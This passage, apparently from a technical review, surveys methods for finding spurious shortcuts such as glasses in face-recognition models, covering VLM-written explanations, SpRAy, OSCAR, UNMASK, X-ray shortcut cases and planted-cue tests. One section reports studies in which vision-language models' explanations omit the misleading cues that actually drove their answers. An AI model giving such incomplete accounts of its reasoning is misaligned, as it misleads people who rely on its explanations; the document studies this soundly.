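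The texts used to train VerLM were not based on any recognition model's decisions. Training therefore taught VerLM to write what Llama would write about a pair of face images, regardless of what determined the match score. The last stage of training also changed the face-recognition network, so the finished system no longer contains the exact network that an investigator might want to explain.

The evaluation compared VerLM's texts with Llama's. On the shorter explanations, VerLM scored 0.399 on METEOR, which measures overlapping words and synonyms, while a simpler design scored 0.334. VerLM also did better on two similar measures. Hannan and colleagues did not report how often VerLM's verdicts were correct, and left testing for faithfulness to future work.

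The 20 published examples suggest that VerLM often uses stock phrases. It gave four different pairs the same list of matching features: an oval face, almond-shaped dark brown eyes, a straight nose, thick eyebrows and fair skin. For a pair that Llama had described as a bald man with blue eyes, VerLM reported dark brown eyes and a slight variation in hair colour. In another case, it described both people as having a straight nose, then cited nose shape as a reason to think they were different people.

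### When the vision-language model makes the decision

If a vision-language model compares the faces itself, its explanation is at least about its own decision. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues tested this in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (August 2026). They gave four open models 200,000 pairs of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of them showing the same person, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 with a justification.

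The best model, Gemma 4, had an equal error rate of 1.3%, measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. MagFace, the best of three dedicated recognition models, had a rate of 5.6%. But at a false match rate of one in 10,000, Gemma rejected 21.4% of genuine pairs, while AdaFace rejected 6.1%. The vision-language models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to set such a strict threshold.

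The dedicated models' results look too poor to be a fair baseline. In the 2025 comparison, AdaFace rejected only 0.9% of genuine pairs from the same collection at the same false match rate. In the 2026 study, allowing ten times as many false matches hardly reduced the share of genuine pairs AdaFace rejected, so most of these errors had little to do with the threshold. The cropping software may have caused them by sometimes picking the wrong person, since several of the study's examples show more than one face. The vision-language models received the uncropped photographs.

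The researchers then gave two models' outputs to a third, which made the final decision. They tried 12 combinations of models with four kinds of input. The lowest equal error rates were:

- 1.17% with the two scores
- 1.22% with the scores and justifications
- 1.08% with the scores and photographs
- 1.06% with all three

The justifications made almost no difference to accuracy. To assess their quality, Estrada-Real and colleagues inspected selected borderline cases and confident errors, checking whether the text referred to visible features and compared the faces. They had no reference answers to check the explanations against, because nobody knows which features a correct explanation should name.

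A model's explanation of its answer can also leave out what influenced that answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models about the colours of polygons in images with added marks pointing to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that wrong answer in 44 of 50 scenes it had answered correctly without the marks, and in 40 of those 44 cases its explanation did not mention the marks. The problem varies a good deal between models, as InternVL3.5-8B mentioned the marks in 27 of its 31 such errors.

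When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, Qwen made 49 errors. Its explanations mentioned the hint in 40 of them but the marks in only 8. An explanation can therefore name one cue and omit another, and a model can still be misled by a cue it names. The omission is more worrying for detecting reliance on glasses, because glasses are also a visual cue.

### Using the text as a source of leads

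An explanation can be useful even if it is not faithful, as long as the investigator treats it as a list of things to test. In the 2026 fusion study, Qwen3-VL's explanation of one pair included "Glasses are worn in both, though frames differ slightly" among the similarities. This does not show that the glasses affected Qwen's score, let alone a recognition model's, but it gives an investigator a good reason to edit the glasses out and check whether the score changes.

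The prompt can easily suppress such leads. Estrada-Real and colleagues prompted the models to look at features such as the eyes, nose and jawline and to ignore background and clothing. Someone searching for spurious cues should instead ask for everything the two photographs have in common, including accessories, lighting and image quality.

Vision-language models can also correct some of a recognition model's errors. With the neutral question, GPT-4o correctly judged all 100 pairs that AdaFace got wrong. For one crowded photograph in the fusion study, Gemma used the justifications to identify that the other two models had compared the wrong people.

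It is less clear how much this would help in ordinary use. Sony and colleagues also selected 2,000 genuine pairs with low AdaFace scores and 2,000 impostor pairs with high ones. GPT-4o classified 74.5% of these pairs correctly, or 78.8% excluding its 221 refusals, compared with 42.0% for AdaFace. But AdaFace got all the selected impostor pairs wrong, so its accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. On a broader sample of 4,489 genuine pairs and 20,000 random impostor pairs, combining AdaFace's scores with those of GPT-4o or Grok-4 brought no improvement.

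Measuring the recognition model's behaviour first connects the words to the model more directly. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) removed one region of the face at a time from both photographs and recorded the change in the match score. A language model then turned the resulting table into a short explanation. The language model could still misreport the table.

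The regions that Doh and colleagues use follow the anatomy of the face and do not include glasses, so the text would probably attribute the effect of frames to the eyes or eyebrows. An investigator could fix this by adding a region for glasses. Removing the same region from both photographs also creates a shared cue, which CorrRISE avoids by masking only one image at a time. In a survey of 61 people, respondents tended to prefer these explanations to ordinary heat maps, but this preference is not evidence that the explanations reflect how the model works.

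### A test of whether the text is faithful

An investigator can test written explanations against the effect of editing the glasses:

1. Collect pairs in which at least one photograph shows glasses. Edit the glasses out and record the recognition model's score and decision before and after.
2. Put the pairs whose decision flips in one group. For each of them, find a pair with similar frames and a similar original score whose score barely changes, and put it in a second group.
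3. Show the unedited pairs to the vision-language model in random order and ask it to explain the recognition model's decision, without mentioning glasses.
4. Have two people mark whether each text gives glasses as a reason, without telling them which group the pair belongs to. A passing mention does not count.
5. Compare how often the texts give glasses as a reason in the two groups.

Suppose each group has 100 pairs, and the texts cite glasses for 40 pairs in the first group and 20 in the second. The difference is 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 32), so the texts contain some information about when glasses matter. If the counts were 90 and 88, the texts would contain almost none, even though 90 out of 100 would look excellent on its own.

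The first count resembles a test from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which inserts words that change a language model's prediction and checks whether its explanation mentions them. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could pass by repeating its whole input. They therefore calculate the correlation between the size of each effect and whether the explanation mentions its cause:

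r = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[ Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)² ]

For glasses, Iᵢ would be the size of the change in the match score for pair i, and Mᵢ would be 1 if the text gives glasses as a reason and 0 if not. This calculation needs a sample with a full range of score changes, not just the two groups. It has the advantage of counting large changes that do not cross the threshold.

The correction can matter a lot. On a set of common-sense questions, the largest Llama 2 model left out only 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answer, but the correlation was 0.08. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it left out more of them, 29%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

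Matching the frames in the second step is important because heavy frames may both change the score more and be mentioned more often by the vision-language model. Without this matching, a vision-language model with no information about the recognition model could seem to explain it. The test can also be repeated with a recognition model known to make little use of glasses. If the explanations mention glasses just as often, they are describing the photographs rather than the recognition model's behavior.

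Even a good result would be weak evidence about any single pair. If removing the glasses flips 2% of decisions in ordinary use, then at the rates of 40% and 20% above, only about 4% of the texts that mention glasses would be about a decision that depended on them.

No published study appears to have run this test on face matches. The closest is *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relationships. Its software edits a feature that the explanation cites, asks the question again, and checks whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. An unchanged answer can pass if the remaining evidence still supports it. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 60% of the time. Because the software edits only what an explanation cites,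 it would not catch a model that relied on glasses without mentioning them.

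## Finding a cue that nobody suspected

A vision-language model may happen to mention an unsuspected cue, but a thorough search has to systematically collect many decisions from the model being tested and look for patterns in their explanations. Generated edits like those of the Detect tool can also be used to search, but only for properties that the image generator controls. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for classifiers, so they need some adaptation to work on a recognition model.

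### Grouping heat maps

A spurious cue often appears in only some of the photographs, so a person who looks at a few dozen heat maps can easily miss it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps for a whole collection of photographs.

The heat maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes the score back through the network one layer at a time:

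Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share of the score that belongs to unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. Each unit hands down its whole share, so the heat of all the pixels adds up to the class score. SpRAy then works like this:

1. Draw a heat map for every photograph in one class.
2. Shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few others that are most similar to it.
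4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and assign each map to a group.
5. Look at examples from each group and judge whether the model is using the object or something else.

The fourth step uses the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, while D lists each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, six heat maps that form two separate triangles give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If a single link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which works on the same principle.

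They tried SpRAy on two models, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises many small patches of an image, and the other was a neural network. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the neural network.

The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two highlighted a small source tag near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

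Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. These edits correspond to the two tests that critics wanted for Clever Hans, which were to take the cue away and to give it at the wrong moment.

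The researchers had already seen the horse tag in individual heat maps before using SpRAy, but SpRAy also found a cue that they had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. Their neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. On pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane photographs in which the heat maps highlighted these strips, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

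Later work relied more on human judgement to form the groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections by plotting each heat map as a point, with similar maps close together, so that a person can see the groups.

Delzer and Bender found that this approach becomes unreliable when the cue is subtle or the exceptions are rare. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair on CelebA photographs in which hair colour was strongly associated with gender. SpRAy didn't separate the photographs by gender, and often grouped them by background colour instead. This may not have been a complete failure, because background colour was probably associated with hair colour by chance in their small sample.

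In Delzer and Bender's smile experiment, every photograph had a watermark and only its boldness varied. SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did. Standard clustering software almost never produced usable groups in any of their experiments, so they mostly had to draw the groups by hand. They knew what they were looking for, and doubted that someone without that knowledge would have got the same results.

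SpRAy has a more basic problem with a cue that affects every image equally. If the cue adds the same heat c to all the maps, the distance between any two of them stays the same:

‖(hᵢ + c) − (hⱼ + c)‖ = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Grouping the maps therefore can't reveal the cue, but averaging them can, provided that the cue is always in the same place and a person recognises the hot spot as suspicious.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

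Two of the best-known cases of shortcuts outside benchmark photographs involve chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Heat maps highlighted the corners of some images, where technicians place a metal marker to show left and right. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis.

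Two other results supported this explanation. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data, and a network trained to identify the hospital system was almost always right.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their heat maps also highlighted text markers on the X-rays. When they tested their models on X-rays from a different source, the models lost half of their predictive performance. They had expected fewer shortcuts in a data set from hospitals in a single region, but models trained on it also did well on X-rays from the same source and poorly on others.

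Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone. The drop on outside data shows that a model relied on something particular to its source, but not what that was, and it could also reflect real differences between patients. The heat maps suggest a specific cue but don't show how much of the drop it explains.

A model can still rely on a spurious cue after its developers have removed the ones they suspected. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes COVID-19 models whose developers had removed large age differences between the patient groups and cropped the X-rays to the lungs. The cropping also removed anything in the corners. The models still learned to recognise the source of the data, perhaps from the patient's posture or the signature of a particular X-ray machine. Similarly, cropping a photograph to the face removes the background but leaves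 the traces of the camera.

### Reviewing internal features class by class

A heat map shows where a cue is but not what the model is responding to there. Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) started from the model's internal features. It studied classes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class studied, the researchers selected the few features that contributed most to the class score. They showed human reviewers the five photographs that activated each feature most strongly, with heat maps. The reviewers decided whether the feature responded to the object itself or to something that tended to appear with it, such as the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

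Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues added a stricter check in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They combined the internal features into a small number of directions for each class, and people again reviewed the highest-scoring photographs for each direction. For the suspicious directions, they collected real photographs that showed the cue without the object. One cue for the class "hummingbird" was a bird feeder. If a classifier labels a photograph of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to cause the error.

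This check avoids the side effects of editing an image, but it can miss a weaker cue. A feeder might raise the score for "hummingbird" enough to change a borderline result, but not enough to produce that label by itself. The equivalent check for face recognition compares photos of two different people wearing identical glasses. Even if such pairs score below the threshold, the glasses may still be raising their scores.

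The review is harder to transfer to face recognition, because a recognition model treats every person as a class during training. One of the ArcFace training sets had 85,000 people, so reviewing five features for each person would take 425,000 judgements.

In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models that learn from images without class labels. They explained the similarity between two embeddings rather than a class score, so their work is closer to face matching. In one of their medical examples, a model treated two X-rays as similar partly because both had text on them. A face-recognition model might similarly match two strangers because both wear glasses.

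### OSCAR: comparing where three models find their evidence

Interpreting groups of heat maps depends heavily on the viewer's judgement. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical test called OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. The user has to name an attribute that might be involved, such as gender, but doesn't have to know which visible details reveal it.

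OSCAR compares three models. The first is the one under examination, for example a classifier that detects blond hair. The second predicts the attribute. The third is a baseline that also detects blond hair, but its training data have roughly equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. The comparison has four steps:

1. Draw a heat map from each model for every test photograph.
2. Divide each map into blocks and rank them from hottest to coldest.
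3. For each model, take the median rank of every block across all the photographs. This gives one profile per model of where it usually finds its evidence.
4. Measure how similar the examined model's profile is to the attribute model's, after allowing for what both share with the baseline.

The last step matters because all three models may concentrate on the middle of the face for ordinary reasons. It uses a partial correlation:

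ρ = (r_ta − r_tb · r_ab) / √[(1 − r_tb²)(1 − r_ab²)]

Here t is the examined model, a is the attribute model, b is the baseline, and each r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles. Suppose the examined model and the attribute model each correlate at 0.6 with the baseline. If their correlation with each other is 0.36, ρ is 0, because the baseline accounts for all of that correlation. If their correlation with each other is 0.70, ρ is 0.53, so the two models share something that the baseline lacks.

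For the CelebA experiment, Achara and colleagues trained a blond-hair classifier on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men, and only 25 each of non-blond women and blond men. On a balanced test set, its lowest accuracy for any group was about 21%. The partial correlation was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how they divided the images. When they increased the two rare groups to 40% of the training data, the partial correlation became negative, and the blocks that contributed most shifted from the lower part of the face to the hair.

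The same experiment gives another example of a model encoding an attribute without relying on it. A probe detected gender almost equally well from the biased model and the balanced one, scoring 0.98 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OSCAR's correlation did distinguish the two models.

To check that the blocks affected the model's answers, the researchers used OSCAR's maps to weaken the internal signals from shortcut blocks and strengthen those from hair-related ones. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%. With shuffled maps, it stayed at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the maps contain useful information, but the researchers changed both sets of signals at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut. The improvement was smaller for another type of network, from 17% to 38%, and chest X-rays showed little or no improvement.

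Each block's contribution is the product of two numbers, one for the examined model and one for the attribute model. Each number measures how far the block's rank in that model departs from what the baseline predicts. The product is positive when both models use the block more than expected, but also when both use it less. An investigator should check which is the case before concluding from a highlighted block that the examined model relies on that part of the face.

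OSCAR's significance test probably also counts too many chance correlations as significant. It shuffles the blocks at random to estimate how large a correlation could arise by chance, which treats the blocks as independent. Neighbouring blocks weren't independent in the main experiments, because these used Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid gives them nearly the same heat.

An investigator could use OSCAR on an age classifier by training a glasses detector as the attribute model, and repeat the test for every other labeled attribute. Applying it to face recognition would take much more work, because the baseline would be a second recognition model trained on data balanced for eyewear.

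### When different photographs have different shortcuts

OSCAR's profiles are medians over the whole test set, so a cue that affects only one photograph in ten can disappear. In a follow-up from August 2026, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues keep the results for each photograph separate. They calculate two maps per photograph. One shows where the examined model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the baseline explains, and the other where it agrees with the baseline beyond what the attribute model explains.

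They join the two maps into one row of numbers per photograph, stack the rows into a table V, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ W · H

H contains eight typical patterns, and W records how strongly each photograph shows each one. No number in either table can be negative, so the patterns cannot cancel each other out. Unlike in SpRAy, a photograph can belong partly to several groups.

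On CelebA, the new study again used a blond-hair classifier with a planted association between hair colour and gender. For a ResNet, accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the groups classified most and least accurately, compared with 5 points for the baseline. A vision transformer, another type of network, misclassified nine of the ten photographs that best represented one of its patterns. Of these ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people. This pattern is not typical, because the researchers chose to display the patterns with the highest error rates.

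The groups also help an investigator decide where to look first. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test photographs and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors in every data set.

Hiding the suspicious regions gave less clear results. When the researchers masked the one-eighth of each CelebA photograph that the shortcut maps rated highest, the ResNet's accuracy and the gap between groups hardly changed. Masking the regions most relevant to hair colour made the gap much larger. Either the ResNet relied little on the supposed shortcut regions, or it could detect gender just as well from the rest of the picture. A masking test can therefore miss a cue that appears in several places at once, so an investigator who suspects glasses should remove the whole pair, including any reflections and shadows.

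### UNMASK: from a correlation to a tested cause

None of these methods names the cue in words and then automatically tests whether the model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that does both for text classifiers. One of its tasks is to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard training data for this task, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", so a model can learn to give that answer whenever the word appears.

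UNMASK searches for such patterns in five stages:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system runs the programs on the examples and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label. A pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on another, with a correction for testing many patterns at once.
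3. It looks at examples in which the pattern points to the wrong answer, such as sentences that contain "never" but don't contradict the first sentence. If the classifier still tends to answer "contradiction", the pattern goes on to the next stage.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program from the first stage checks that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
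5. The system compares the classifier's output before and after the edit. It counts the pattern as a cause if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

For the sentence task, ten patterns passed the second stage. Editing confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but that RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively, relied on only six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, so an investigator who checked only the correlation would have reported it as a shortcut.

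Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews. Words like "wonderful" go with positive reviews because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. UNMASK found many such words, but editing confirmed none of the 13 it could test. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other positive words presumably kept the classifier's output from changing much. The result shows that rewriting a text doesn't by itself move the output much, which makes the positive findings on the sentence task more credible.

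As with edits to faces, changing one pattern in the editing stage can change other things too. People who checked 100 of the accepted edits found that 94 preserved the correct answer. When several patterns appear in one text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern. It also can't find a cue that is hard to write as a simple rule, such as a writing style.

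The order of the stages would suit a search of face photographs, though Ravuru and Srivastava did not test images. The rules would check for visible features, such as whether both people wear glasses, instead of words. The system would then compare how often each feature appears in false matches and in other impostor pairs, and edit only the features that pass this comparison.

### Cues in the whole image, or in every image

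Grouping heat maps doesn't help find cues such as blur, lighting or camera noise, which have no particular location. Finding them requires measuring properties of the whole image.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for unsuspected cues in COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers use "detectives", small classifiers that they first test to confirm that each responds to one kind of cue, such as sharpness. If the sharpness detective can then separate the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, sharpness predicts the diagnosis in that data set. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

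For face recognition, an investigator could compare the sharpness, contrast and colour of the photographs in each pair and see how well the differences predict whether both show the same person. If they predict it well, a model could use them as a shortcut. To test whether the model does, the investigator can blur or recolour one photograph in each pair and measure how the match score changes.

A cue that appears in every photograph is harder to find because there are no photographs without it for comparison. In the invented example from earlier, two strangers score 0.10 when neither wears glasses and 0.34 when both do. If everyone in a test collection wore glasses, almost all the impostor scores would be too high, so the operator would set a higher threshold and have no unusual group of pairs to investigate. The problem would appear only when the system was used on people without glasses.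 The X-ray researchers needed images from other hospitals for the same reason.

An investigator should include photographs from at least one other source, preferably with different cameras and a different group of people. A change in error rates would show that there is something to look for, but it would not identify the cue.

### A search through false matches

A recognition model's errors are the most useful place to start. If a cue makes strangers look alike, pairs that share it should be overrepresented among the false matches. No published study appears to have combined the following steps for face recognition, but each step draws on a method that researchers have tested elsewhere.

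**Collecting the false matches.** The investigator first divides the people in a labelled collection into two halves, one for finding cues and one for checking them. With 1,000 people and ten photographs of each, one half gives about 12.5 million impostor pairs. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, about 125 of these will match. At one in a million, only about 12 would, so the search may need a lower threshold than the system uses. Some of the highest-scoring pairs will be labelling mistakes, with two photographs of the same person under different names, and the investigator should remove these by hand first.

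Each false match should be compared with an impostor pair that the system correctly rejected, made up of people similar in age, gender and ethnicity to those in the false match. Otherwise, the search will mostly rediscover that strangers of the same age and gender look more alike. The pairs should not be matched on accessories or image quality, because these are what the search is meant to find.

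To group the explanations, an investigator first draws two similarity maps for each pair, one per photograph, with a method such as CorrRISE or FAME, then shrinks the maps and joins them into one list of numbers. The order of the photographs is arbitrary, so the distance between two pairs should be the smaller of the distances with and without swapping the photographs in one pair. Otherwise, the same cue could end up in two groups. The investigator then groups the maps as in SpRAy and plots them so that a person can correct the groups. The data should also include measurements of sharpness, colour and contrast, and the camera or source if the files record it, because the maps will probably miss these.

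To name the feature that each group has in common, two reviewers can look at the group's photographs, mixed with comparison pairs, and say separately what the pairs in the group share. A heat map alone can mislead, because a group with heat around the eyes might share heavy frames, thick eyebrows or only good lighting on the upper face. If the reviewers can't agree on a name, the group may still be real, but nobody can edit the shared feature until someone can describe it.

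**Check the name on the other half.** Suppose that both people wear glasses in 40 of the 125 false matches in the second half, compared with 20 of 125 comparison pairs. The odds ratio is:

(40 × 105) / (85 × 20) ≈ 2.5

The odds that both people wear glasses are therefore about two and a half times as high among the false matches. A single photograph can appear in many false matches, so an investigator should limit the number of pairs per person. Otherwise, one man with unusual glasses could produce the whole result.

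To test whether the glasses cause the false matches, an investigator can remove them from both photographs in each pair and measure the match score again, applying the checks on editing described earlier. The investigator can then add similar glasses to both photographs in pairs that the system correctly rejected. If the scores fall in the first test and rise in the second, the glasses are at least part of the reason for the false matches.

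The same search can start from genuine pairs that the system rejected, using dissimilarity maps instead of similarity maps. In either case, if an edit leaves the scores unchanged, the reviewers probably named the wrong feature. The investigator can then return to the group and look for something that often appears with glasses, such as a tilted head, a reading lamp or the camera in a particular office.

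## How well explanations detect shortcuts planted on purpose

Editing an image can confirm that a suspected cue affects a model, but it doesn't show how many other cues an explanation method missed or how often the method points to cues that have no effect. To measure these errors, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. They usually create such models by planting a spurious cue in the training data.

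### Why researchers plant cues

For an ordinary model, researchers have no correct explanation to check a method's output against. If a heat map highlights a man's glasses, the model may rely on them or the map may be wrong. If experimenters put glasses on everyone in one class of the training data and on nobody else, they know that the model could learn to use glasses as a shortcut.

Researchers who plant a shortcut still have to check that the model learned it, because models sometimes ignore a planted cue. They also need a comparison model that does not use the cue. A method that highlighted glasses in every model would look perfect if researchers tested it only on models that rely on glasses.

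The main drawback of testing with planted shortcuts is that they tend to be unusually strong. A cue that appears in every photograph of one class predicts that class much better than glasses predict identity, so a method that finds planted cues may still miss weaker ones.

### Wolves in the snow

The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. LIME hides different parts of an image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

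The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

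This is good evidence that an explanation can draw people's attention to a visible cue. But nearly half the students had thought of snow without any explanation, helped by two of the classifier's mistakes, which revealed its rule. No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking longer about the question. The students also never saw explanations of a good classifier, and LIME might have made them distrust that one too.

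Another experiment in the paper compared two models that sorted texts about Christianity and atheism. One relied heavily on details such as email headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on the original test, compared with 88.6% for the other model, but on a new collection of web pages it scored only 57.3%, compared with 69.0%. After seeing explanations of both models side by side, most of the online workers chose the one that did better on the new pages. This task is easier than an audit, where the investigator usually has one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

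### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed a stricter test. They trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. They planted one cue (a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in a single class of the training images.

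To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = P(the model answers j with the cue | it does not answer j without the cue)

Class j is the class that had the cue in training. If a model puts 200 untagged hand X-rays in other classes, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to class j, its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

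These cut-offs leave out models that depend moderately on the cue, and a face-recognition model with a serious glasses problem could be one of them. In the invented example from earlier, glasses add the same component to every wearer's embedding, and the match threshold is 0.30. Suppose the scores of strangers without glasses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07. About one pair in 100,000 would then match. If both people wore glasses, every pair that would otherwise score at least 0.048 would match, which is about one pair in four. That rate would be disastrous for a border gate, but the equivalent spurious score is only about 0.25.

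### Comparing the heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map. Plain gradients measure how quickly the class score changes with each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the original. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

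The researchers compared maps using a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it to calculate three main measures and a variant of the third:

- **Known cue:** the similarity between a cue-reliant model's map of an image with the cue and an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
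- **Cause for concern:** the similarity between the maps that a cue-reliant model and a normal model produce for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would warn an investigator who had only such images.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between the two models' maps for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the cue too.
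- **False alarm, ideal map:** the similarity between the normal model's map of an image with the cue and the ideal map. A high value is again bad.

The results for the hospital tag were:

| Task and measure | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
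| Hand: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hand: false alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee: known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee: cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knee: false alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knee: false alarm, ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs: known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
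| Dogs: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dogs: false alarm, ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When an image contained the tag, the maps of cue-reliant models tended to mark it, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps failed with the blurred background, where the known-cue values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

However, the maps of normal models also resembled the ideal map. In the dog task, plain gradients gave a value of 0.76 for models that ignored the tag and 0.71 for models that relied on it, so an investigator who saw heat on the tag could not have used it to tell whether a model relied on the tag.

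Part of this may come from the similarity index. An ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any mostly blank map will resemble it somewhat. Earlier research also found that guided backpropagation's maps depend little on what the upper layers of a network have learned. The method did best on the known-cue measure, but it also produced the highest false-alarm values in every task. Eyeglass frames have strong edges too, so an investigator should check how strongly the maps highlight them in a model known to make little use of them.

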